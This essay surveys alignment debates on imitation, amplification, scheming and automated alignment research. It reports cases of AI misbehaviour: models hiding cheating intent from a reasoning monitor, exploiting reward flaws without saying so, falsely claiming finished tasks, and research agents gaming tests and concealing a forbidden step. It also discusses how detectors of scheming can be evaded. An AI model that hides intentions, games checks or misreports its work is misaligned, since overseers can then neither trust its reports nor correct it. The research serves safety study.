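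Yudkowsky told his critics that he hadn't meant to compare the two tasks at every level of performance. He was answering "Nope" to people who thought imitation must stop at human ability. Kulveit's objection doesn't refute the narrower claim that it need not stop there. The stronger claim, that models would probably not think as people do, doesn't follow from the training task alone.

Another reader asked how well a future GPT would play chess if it had learned only from human games, and expected it to play brilliant human chess but lose badly to a chess engine. Someone replied that texts often state a result before the events that led to it, so if developers began the game record with a note that White wins, a good enough predictor would have to supply winning moves.

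Conditioning a predictor on success amounts to a search. If a club player beats a grandmaster once in 100 games, a perfect predictor of those games, conditioned on the club player winning, makes every winning game 100 times as likely as before. That is the same factor as in Taylor's quantilizer with q set to 1/100, so conditioning gives the same protection, which also disappears when a request is for something people almost never achieve. An imitator is therefore as safe as the person it copies only while its users ask for things that person would ordinarily do.

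### Six stories about a murderous imitator

Cohen and Hutter published a general case for the safety of imitation in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. To support it, they point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. One reader objected that nobody knows what people would do with such power, since nobody has had it. The reader still thought imitation was probably safe, because copying people seemed unlikely to confer that much power. Amplification can't rely on this reason, because it aims to produce assistants that can do more than any person.

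Most of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter try to refute involve some part of the imitator taking control of the whole. According to one, which they trace to Yudkowsky, a good predictor has to decide what to think about, and the part that makes these choices in pursuit of accurate predictions realizes it could predict better if it controlled the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part has no reason to believe its choices affect the world. Everything it has observed is consistent with its choices affecting only a calculation that ends when the prediction comes out. Its observations also fit an explanation in which its choices affect a computer on Earth, which can affect other things, but that explanation needs extra rules to connect the choices to the world, and nothing the system has observed supports those rules.

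This is a good argument about a model that only predicts text. It's weaker for the agents developers now train to run commands on a computer and read the output, because those agents have plenty of evidence that their choices have effects outside the calculation.

Yudkowsky also argues that a model able to simulate people making plans must be able to make plans, and will discover that power helps with nearly any plan. Cohen and Hutter accept that such a model can plan. But a planning routine has to be given a goal, a set of available actions and a description of their effects, and it returns only a plan. If the model simulates a manager who wants to buy computers, the routine may work out which emails the manager should send, but it doesn't send them, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't explain why another part of the model would.

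Two of the arguments concern how the model interprets what it has seen. The researcher David Krueger suggested that "do X as well as possible" may be a simpler rule than "do X as a person would," so a model might learn the simpler rule and take over the world to make sure it achieves X. Cohen and Hutter question how a system could be smart enough to take over the world and still unable to tell human plans from optimal ones. The writer Gwern Branwen described a model that infers it is a character in a story about a superintelligence and acts the part. Cohen and Hutter answer that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an accurate imitation of one would write a story without a workable plan.

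Christiano makes the strangest argument, which he considers only possibly correct. A predictor has to consider many explanations of its data, and one might be that intelligent beings in some imagined universe are broadcasting the data to gain its trust, so that they can later slip in a false prediction that serves their ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to choose which world to broadcast from a range of possible worlds, and that a predictor can always prefer the simpler explanation that its data came directly from that range.

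Cohen and Hutter's reply to the argument about deceptive models bears most directly on distillation. A model that hides its aims during training, like the one that takes door A so that it can later take door B, must contain some part that works out what a person would do. During training, the scheming part only has to let that answer through, which Cohen and Hutter write that a rock could do. Training keeps adjusting every weight towards better predictions, so it should gradually turn the scheming part into something useful or replace it with a part that always lets the answer through.

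Cohen and Hutter don't claim that their argument is conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. It is most convincing if the schemer and the imitator are separate. Christiano had granted that predicting people who solve hard problems probably requires plan search. If so, the planning part is in use, and training would tend to preserve it. Cohen and Hutter answer that weights used for both scheming and imitation would still lose the unused ability, as a network trained on pictures and music forgets the music after further training on pictures alone.

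*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a learner that can ask for help from the person it imitates. The learner starts out knowing nothing about the person and keeps a set of models that could explain their behaviour. It gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model gives it, and uses the leftover probability to ask the person what to do. If three leading models put the chance of a dangerous act at 90%, 2% and 1%, the learner takes that action with a probability of 1%. The paper proves that events which would be unlikely with the person in charge stay unlikely with the learner in charge, within a calculable limit, and that the learner's questions quickly become rarer.

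This result is close to what Christiano needed in 2018, when he thought developers could catch hostile predictors with few human samples. One honest model in the set can block whatever the others predict. But the theorem applies to an ideal learner that can weigh every model separately, and developers don't train language models that way.

### Alien concepts

Yudkowsky also wrote in 2022 that an AI's thoughts use different concepts from ours and are "utterly alien on a staggering scale." If so, an assistant could copy every answer a person gives about keeping people in control and still mean something different by those answers.

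By 2024 he held a more graded view, which he described in a comment to John Wentworth. He expected a model's concepts to match human ones fairly well where they serve only to predict nature, and said it wouldn't surprise him to find thoughts about electrons inside a model. He expected more divergence in concepts about what one can do with things, and the most in concepts that depend on the thinker's own mind. His example was "easy to understand," which people judge partly by how much effort something takes them, while an AI may have no such thing as effort. He put human values and corrigibility in this last group. He also doubted that developers could use machine learning to reliably aim a model at a concept of their choice, even one it shared with them.

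Wentworth agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" as people do, but thought it might still have the concept in order to predict people. He also doubted that corrigibility belonged in the last group. Yudkowsky had described it through a thought experiment about what an AI would want from a second AI it was building, knowing that it might make mistakes. Wentworth thought that, although this description took an AI's internal point of view, what the second AI should do, such as leaving its maker able to correct it, might be a fairly plain fact about the world.

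Another commenter pointed out that human behaviour depends on human values, so a good predictor of people should represent those values somewhere. The commenter didn't expect this to make the model share them. Both replies give some reason to think an overseer could find the right concept inside a model, but neither includes a way to make the model act on it.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives and that a superintelligence with such drives would create a world worthless to people. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* and now works at Anthropic, finds the premise plausible but thinks the conclusion doesn't follow. If a model's motives are alien, it will behave strangely on some unfamiliar inputs, but those may not be the inputs that matter, and the strange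 behaviour may not be an attempt to seize power. Image classifiers, for example, can mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus, yet they handle most new pictures well.

Carlsmith traces the argument to an older worry that any flaw in the values of an AI built to run the universe would be disastrous. He thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, and he knows of no comparable argument that a slight flaw in that disposition would ruin it.

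A questioner replied that classifiers don't search. Two people may agree about every ordinary situation but disagree strongly about the best of all possible options, because a hard search turns up options neither had considered. Carlsmith agreed that this was the right place to worry, but he answered that refusing to do certain things isn't a matter of maximizing a quantity. An honest person refuses to lie, and doesn't look for the action that minimizes the lies told in the world. Someone whose idea of honesty is slightly unusual is probably not dangerous. But he conceded that an AI that pursues long-term results will look for ways around whatever it has learned to refuse.

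### Adding rewards to imitation

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, brought this kind of search to language models on a large scale. It writes out long reasoning before it answers, and reinforcement learning strengthened whatever reasoning led to good answers. Abram Demski had worked on agent foundations at MIRI, but he considered human imitation "a relatively safe outer-optimization target," and in *o1 is a bad idea* (2024) he regretted the industry's move away from it.

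He thought models like GPT-4 were doing roughly what they appeared to be doing. When someone asked for help with taxes, for example, the model made an honest attempt to help. Such models had also absorbed informal human concepts that MIRI had expected to have to formalize. GPT-4 doesn't propose eliminating all life when asked for a plan to eliminate cancer. But Demski warned that these concepts were rough copies that a strong search could exploit, and reinforcement learning performs that kind of search.

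In the comments, Demski wrote that progress in language models supported Christiano's side in some debates with Yudkowsky, though he would have to think harder about exactly which ones. He had expected it to be difficult to build a system that understood requests and cared about them as well as GPT-4 did. He didn't think this contradicted Yudkowsky's claim that an AI can understand human values without caring about them, because he took that claim to be about systems far smarter than people. At GPT-4's level, he saw no clear difference between understanding a value and holding it. The concession is limited, but it comes from someone trained in the other programme and concerns the range of ability in which amplification would have to start.

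One commenter expected the lessons from imitation to carry over to models like o1, because training would still give them frequent feedback. The commenter argued that an AI that gets feedback only after a year of work would learn too slowly to compete, and that chess programs have been superhuman for decades without seeking power. Demski answered that he had shorter tasks in mind, such as writing a complete formal proof or winning a text-based game, with a reward for success. Chess programs are harmless because their game includes nothing outside the board, while language models deal with the whole world.

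Developers have one widely used safeguard against what rewards do to an imitator. They train the model to earn rewards but subtract a penalty for moving away from the original predictor:

score = reward − β × KL(model ‖ predictor)

Here KL is the divergence used in Christiano's block-stacking robot example, and β sets its weight. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the KL term stops being reliable when the predictor has learned to predict a trusted person and the agent is advanced enough.

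The penalty is weakest in unfamiliar situations, where the predictor is unsure what the trusted person would do. If the predictor gives a harmful act a probability of one in a trillion, an agent that always commits the act incurs a penalty of ln(10¹²), or about 28. If the agent first brings about a situation unlike anything in the data, the predictor may give the act a probability of one in 1,000, and the penalty falls to about 7. The trusted person might refuse just as firmly in both cases, but the penalty depends on the predictor's estimate of what the person would do.

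Cohen and colleagues said the systems of the time were too weak to show exactly this failure, but they fine-tuned a language model and found signs that the problem was relevant in practice. They suggested replacing the rule in the paper's title with "don't do anything I mightn't do." An agent that follows this rule asks for help when it is unsure whether the person would take a given action, much like the learner in the 2022 theorem.

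### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Demski's other complaint about o1 was that its written reasoning might become harder to trust. GPT-4 was not trained to prompt itself towards better answers, so when its written steps helped, they probably helped because of their meaning. Training like o1's rewards any pattern of words that leads to the right answer, even if the pattern works for reasons unrelated to its meaning, so a model could in principle develop a private language. Demski quoted Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, as saying that reinforcement learning has been done properly when models stop reasoning in English.

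One commenter ranked four kinds of system from safest to least safe. The first was a model trained mostly by imitation, with people arranging many calls to it into something like a bureaucracy, which is close to amplification. The second was a model trained to reason at length, with precautions to keep the reasoning honest. The third was the same model without those precautions, and the fourth was a model that doesn't reason in words at all. The commenter expected the less safe systems to be more capable, and expected companies to move toward them.

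One such precaution is to have another model reword the reasoning halfway through. If rewording alone changes the answer, the original words conveyed something other than their meaning. Demski thought the rewording would have to be very thorough, and warned that rewarding reasoning for being easy to read wouldn't help, since a readable sentence can still contain a pattern that only the model responds to.

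In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested how much a model's written reasoning reveals about how it reached its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had almost certainly used the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The researchers also let a model learn to exploit flaws in its reward. It exploited them nearly every time, but in most of the test settings it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

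A hint takes almost no thought to use, so a model can easily leave it out of its written reasoning. A long plan is harder to leave out, because a model can do only so much computation for each word and has to keep its intermediate results somewhere. Consistent with this, OpenAI researchers reported in December 2025 that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. They also found that reading the reasoning caught more misbehaviour than watching a model's actions alone, and that reinforcement learning in the leading models of the time hadn't made the reasoning much less informative.

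The wording of models' reasoning had begun to drift from ordinary English, though. While deciding whether to cheat, an OpenAI model repeatedly wrote phrases such as "disclaim marinade" and "they parted illusions" among plain remarks about who might be watching. A reader can tell that the model is thinking about detection, but not what the odd phrases contribute.

Another OpenAI experiment from 2025 poses the biggest problem for amplification. Researchers used a second model to read the reasoning of a model that cheated on programming tasks, and penalized it whenever the reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but learned to keep the intention out of its reasoning. The researchers recommended that developers not apply such penalties directly to written reasoning. Yudkowsky had predicted this result in his 2022 list, arguing that training against a detector of bad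 thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The version of amplification that Zhu described relies on penalties of this kind, which train the model to hide its intentions unless the group can see more than the model writes.

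## 2022 to 2026: Letting AI systems do alignment research

By 2022 Christiano no longer expected amplification alone to be enough, but other researchers had begun to use its inductive argument for a different plan, in which AI systems do alignment research and each generation works out how to make the next one safe. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, described a version in 2022, and OpenAI started a similar project called "superalignment" in 2023.

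In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at AISI clearly describe the plan, though they doubt that it will work. Developers first establish that Agent 0 isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Copies of Agent 0 then work with people on ways to align Agent 1, and together they estimate how likely it is that Agent 1 is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which helps to do the same for Agent 2. The hope is that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessor can do the research needed to align it.

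A research team of AI systems replaces the amplified group, and the training the team recommends replaces distillation. Since the new model doesn't have to reproduce the team's answers, developers can use the methods that work best. But they now have to be able to tell whether the team's research is right.

### Checking and inventing

In his June 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argued that people can't work out everything an AI's plan would do if the AI is powerful enough to remove the danger from other AI projects. He reasoned that such an AI must know things that people don't, and that if they could predict all the effects of its plan, it would be weaker than they are in the field the plan covers. He compared this to sending a correct design for an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century, who wouldn't see from the design why the air comes out cold because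 they don't know the physics it relies on.

Christiano took the argument to also cover an AI's contributions to alignment research. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he called it "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", arguing that in almost every field of research and development it is much easier to check a result than to produce one. The air conditioner example shows where they differ. People in the thirteenth century couldn't check the design by reading it, but they could build the machine and feel the air, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about plans that nobody can safely try out.

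Christiano expected AI to help people check alignment proposals. Developers could train one AI to criticize another's proposals and keep searching until they found a critic that raised compelling objections. Yudkowsky expected very intelligent AI systems to cooperate with each other against people. Christiano replied that the method relies on training to select good critics, whatever incentives the systems have to cooperate. He also doubted that AI would become superhuman at manipulating people before it became superhuman at research, since developers would train it mainly for research and give it tools designed for that purpose.

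The answer depends partly on where bad proposals come from. Suppose that one proposal in 100 is sound, and that reviewers accept every sound proposal along with one unsound proposal in 1,000. About 91% of the accepted proposals are then sound, even if the reviewers couldn't have invented any of them. If a system has instead learned what reviewers like, so that half of its unsound proposals get through, only about 2% of the accepted proposals are sound. Christiano's evidence from ordinary research comes mostly from the first situation, in which mistakes aren't designed to please the reviewer. Training an AI on reviewers' approval makes the second situation more likely.

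Christiano's view also requires critics to improve as fast as the proposals they examine, and lessons from weaker systems to carry over to stronger ones. He accepted that developers must align the first dangerously capable system on the first try, and that nothing will force them to solve the problem beforehand. But he thought they could learn a great deal from earlier failures. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if the most important errors don't appear in earlier systems, or if neither people nor AI critics can recognize them.

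Christiano also made a more modest claim, that AI would be able to suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose changes well before it became catastrophically dangerous. He expected that it could greatly speed up alignment research by the time it could double the pace of AI research. He conceded that this doesn't remove the problem, since people who can't solve alignment have little reason to assume that AI systems will.

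### Clymer's chain of researchers

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argued in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025) that people in his field should aim to replace themselves with AI and leave most of the work on superintelligence to it. He set two conditions for doing this safely. First, the AI must be better than the people it replaces at everything the work requires. Developers could test this, for example, by leaving the safety research of 2024 out of its training data and asking it to rediscover the results. Second, the AI must be at least as trustworthy as those people, which he expected to be harder to establish.

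In the comments, Yudkowsky asked what simple principle would let judges who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones produce an AI whose arguments deserve trust. He imagined Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, trying in 2020 to train an AI that would tell it if its forecasts were groundless. Whenever the foundation runs an essay contest about its mistakes, the judges give the prize to someone who says the risk is even smaller than the foundation thinks. An AI trained on those verdicts will learn to be reassuring. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have the same problem, because an AI trained against a flawed judge learns to exploit the judge's flaws.

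Clymer agreed that training an AI to say what its makers want to hear would fail. He suggested training a model to simulate an excellent researcher doing a small amount of work, such as Yudkowsky working for three months. Many copies would together produce what Yudkowsky might produce in six months, and use that work to build a six-month simulation. The six-month simulation would build a twelve-month one, and so on, up to many decades. Clymer thought ten copies with three months each could check whether a six-month simulation was as competent as it should be. He later called the proposal "iterated amplification".

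Twelve doublings turn three months into 1,024 years. If each of the twelve handovers had a 99% chance of preserving the researcher's good intentions, all twelve would succeed about 89% of the time. Clymer hoped to do better by using a varied population of simulations, which would tend to break in different ways and could notice and repair each other's faults. Variety helps less if the simulations all inherit the same fault from the model that runs them.

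Yudkowsky doubted that the chain could start. He didn't think anyone could train an "actress" to simulate him successfully without her becoming dangerous, because a mind at that level starts to reflect on itself. He reused his 2018 comparison with government, this time imagining people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, and so on up to 140. Clymer accepted the comparison on the condition that "controlling" be changed to "creating".

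Yudkowsky then suggested that the plan fails at its first step if it is hard to get trustworthy work from an actress playing him through a thousand years of thought. Clymer answered that the people at the start couldn't restrain the simulations at the end and wouldn't need to. Each simulation would restrain its successor while testing it on short tasks, then trust it to build the next one. The last simulations would be able to betray people, but people could trust them not to.

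Clymer explains how trust might pass from one simulation to the next, but not how to get a first simulation that deserves trust. He said he wouldn't be surprised if the early ones turned dangerous by default, and that preventing this was most of the problem left for people to solve. Even a perfect simulation might end up with different goals, because no one has ever thought for a thousand years and we don't know whether the real Yudkowsky would still want the same things at the end.

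### What to do after catching a schemer

Clymer thought developers might be able to detect a simulation that planned to behave well until it could choose its successor. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, asked what they would do after detecting one. He expected that training against signs of scheming would mostly make the model better at scheming. OpenAI's 2025 experiment with penalties on written reasoning had a similar result.

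Another commenter proposed keeping the detector out of training and using it only to accept or reject finished models. Suppose 20 out of 100 ways of training a model produce an honest one and the other 80 produce a schemer. The detector catches 90% of schemers and never flags an honest model. The 20 honest models pass, along with 8 schemers, so 71% of the models that pass are honest. If developers instead trained every schemer until the detector stopped flagging it, and the schemers learned only to hide, the share of honest models would stay at 20%.

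This is a considerable improvement, but somebody replied that rejecting models resembles a slow form of training. Developers who keep changing their methods until a model passes are still selecting for models that pass, including those the detector can't read. Habryka thought developers mostly wouldn't know whether they had made progress or just lost the detector's signal. Clymer agreed that this made the work tricky. He suggested using one detector to test whether training against another had removed the scheming, and looking for detectors that are harder to fool.

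### From simulated researchers to a general method

One commenter objected to the later steps of the chain, arguing that many short-lived copies can't always do the work of one long-lived researcher because some calculations have to happen in order. If a program scrambles a number a million times, each time starting from the previous result, a thousand computers will finish no sooner than one. Copies could work in turn, but the commenter pointed out that Ought's relay of programmers had tried roughly this and failed.

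Clymer defended the chain only as an illustration of how safety might survive several handovers, and admitted it was probably "very suboptimal". He instead expected developers to train AI systems smarter than themselves, mostly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and then fine-tune them on tasks that are hard to check. Those systems would train their successors in much the same way until they discovered a better method.

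The commenter replied that this plan relies on success at checkable tasks carrying over to judging whether the next AI is safe, which nobody can check. Clymer agreed that this was roughly right, but added that he would look at how the AI changes its mind. If it responds to new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people do, and isn't faking its good behaviour, he would expect many years of its reasoning to turn out about as well as many years of theirs.

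That is a better answer to the essay contest than the chain of simulations. The foundation could check how the AI revises its views on old forecasting questions whose answers are now known, without having to agree with it about AI. It would still have to assume that the AI reasons the same way about a question with no known answer, especially one that affects the AI's own future.

An AI can also fail the new task without having faked anything. Another commenter imagined a kind and well-behaved musician who is put in charge of a country's economy and does terrible damage. This doesn't mean the earlier kindness was false, because the musician never had the skills to run an economy. Clymer answered that AIs doing research would follow instructions and wouldn't need to settle new moral questions in high-stakes situations. The commenter replied that these AIs would be making almost all the decisions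 about their successors. Developers can reduce this risk by handing over less. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs* considers deferring fully on some tasks while developers keep restraints on the rest, and expects this to matter well before developers defer on everything.

### Which research people can judge

Joe Carlsmith agrees that some alignment research is hard to judge but doesn't think all of it is. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he aims for an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best people. He argues that building this AI is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who thinks people could eventually build one without AI help should also accept that they could build the AI researcher first and then use its help.

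He distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. A reader may trust a textbook on string theory after checking its contents, or because physicists with good reputations wrote it. People who evaluate a colleague's research usually have some evidence about the process, such as good reason to think the colleague is honestly trying. They may have much less evidence of this kind about an AI, and would then need to be better at judging the work itself.

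Carlsmith thinks people can judge alignment experiments about as well as they judge ordinary science, which has a good record. Conceptual research is harder to judge, because the main method is that "humans think about it", and alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is good. He would automate the experimental work first and use it to study the hard cases, for example by testing ways to detect scheming or to help people judge difficult arguments. This order is sensible, but the plan needs experiments to answer enough of the conceptual questions, or at least to show which evaluation methods can be trusted.

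Yudkowsky and Soares reject plans to have AI systems do alignment research in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that fairly weak AI could help people interpret what happens inside a network, but argue that people could discover a system has dangerous aims without knowing how to build one that lacks them. In their view, an AI able to solve alignment for a superintelligence would have to be so capable that developers would need to have aligned it already.

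Carlsmith expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of top-level alignment research as well. If so, the research ability arrives no later than the danger. This contradicts the book only if the ability arrives early enough before the danger for people to use it. Carlsmith lists running out of time among the most serious ways the plan could fail even if people build the AI researcher, and thinks restraint in developing more capable AI remains extremely important.

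If neither people nor AI systems could solve the problem, Carlsmith would consider making people more capable, for example by copying a human brain into a computer. Yudkowsky puts much more weight on this kind of option. A LessWrong comment quotes him as ranking work to increase adult human intelligence among the world's most important projects, second only to preventing the creation of superintelligence in the near and medium term. Carlsmith supports careful work on making people more capable but worries that it would require too long a pause.

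### Errors without any scheming

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment could fail catastrophically even if no agent ever schemes. Alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Agents that learn from human approval on those tasks will make errors, and the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

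Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on later work to correct their mistakes, because the next piece of evidence after a mistaken safety assessment may be a deployed AI that works against people. By contrast, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until later experiments and theories corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues also expect some of an AI agent's mistakes to look unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name the file for a test of scheming "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model being tested.

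Current models already misreport their work under pressure. Bowkis and colleagues cite results in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of samples. People can currently catch many such errors because they can often run the code, so the results are stronger evidence that agents will make misleading claims than that the claims will go unnoticed.

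Combining results that are each correct can also be dangerous. Suppose developers run five tests, and each would miss a scheming model 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, a schemer passes all five about once in 3,000 tries. But if there is a 5% chance that all five rely on the same false assumption, and that assumption would let a schemer pass every test, its overall chance of passing is about 5%, roughly 160 times as high. Research by copies of one model is likely to share such assumptions, and each added experiment can make the evidence look stronger without reducing this risk.

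### Anthropic's automated researchers

In an Anthropic study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested the part of the plan where success is easiest to measure. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception, flattering agreement with users, giving in to jailbreaks and seeking power. The models being corrected were small, with about two to seven billion parameters.

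For each kind of misbehaviour, four agents surveyed the published research, and five others then competed and cooperated to find a training method. An agent proposed a method, wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests. The agents knew which tests they faced but never saw the questions. The score was the geometric mean of the progress towards perfect behaviour on each test, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. The evaluation also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

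Each attempt started a fresh session, and an agent knew its earlier work only through a memory file and a shared forum. Ought's relay players were in a similar position. But the agents received a score after each attempt, so they could tell which work was worth continuing, whereas the relay players learned little until somebody had the final answer.

The best-scoring method for each of the ten kinds of misbehaviour also improved the model on a test the agents didn't know about. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in almost every case they reduced misbehaviour in open-ended conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents worked against only one safety test, their improvements didn't carry over like this. A varied set of imperfect tests therefore worked much better than any single one, which gives some support both to Christiano's position on checking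 and to Yudkowsky's fear of training against a single flawed judge.

Chen and colleagues also asked for ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people had one attempt and couldn't improve an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. Even if all 150 were equally good, the best would score more than two and a half standard deviations above their average by luck alone. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, but they conclude that agents can supply promising methods in numbers that people can't match. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with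 the $150 paid to each researcher.

Starting from a human idea didn't help either: agents given one did no better in 30 runs than agents that chose their own direction did in another 30. This suggests that agents don't need much guidance on problems that already have good tests. But people had chosen the problems and tests, and both groups of agents had read the same human research.

The study came closest to having one model generation align another when agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version approached the released model's scores on the ten problems. Chen and colleagues warn that this result doesn't apply to alignment as a whole. A model can improve on all ten tests and still have a hidden aim that none of them measures.

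Chen and colleagues found and excluded cheating by agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to resemble the tests, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. That reviewer was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. Even without a long-term plan against people, an agent that hides a step to win approval can mislead anyone who relies on its research.

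### Which objections from 2018 still apply

Some of the objections in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* barely apply to AI researchers like these. The agents see the whole problem, unlike clerks following a rulebook that none of them understands. They don't have to imitate anyone exactly, so developers don't need millions of samples of human thought or a way to pick out one honest predictor among a million. The difficulty of imitation does apply to Clymer's simulated Yudkowsky, but Clymer didn't expect developers to build it.

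The X-and-only-X problem applies almost unchanged, with a research paper in place of the program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Reviewers may be able to check that a training method improves behaviour on their tests but unable to check that it does nothing else. The objection that amplification only moves the alignment problem to its first round now applies to Agent 0.

Wei Dai's third guarantee has also come up again. Bowkis and colleagues say that if the next agent will do alignment research, the safety assessment must also cover whether that research can be judged well enough to assess the agent after it. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing failures that already had tests.

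The new plan is weaker than Christiano's in one respect. Amplification was supposed to make the overseeing group stronger than the model in training, whereas Agent N has to help judge a more capable Agent N+1. Many copies of Agent N working for a long time may make up the difference. If they divide the judgment into small pieces, they face the obfuscated arguments problem that Barnes and Christiano found. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods such as debate have no good way to combine evidence with correlated errors.
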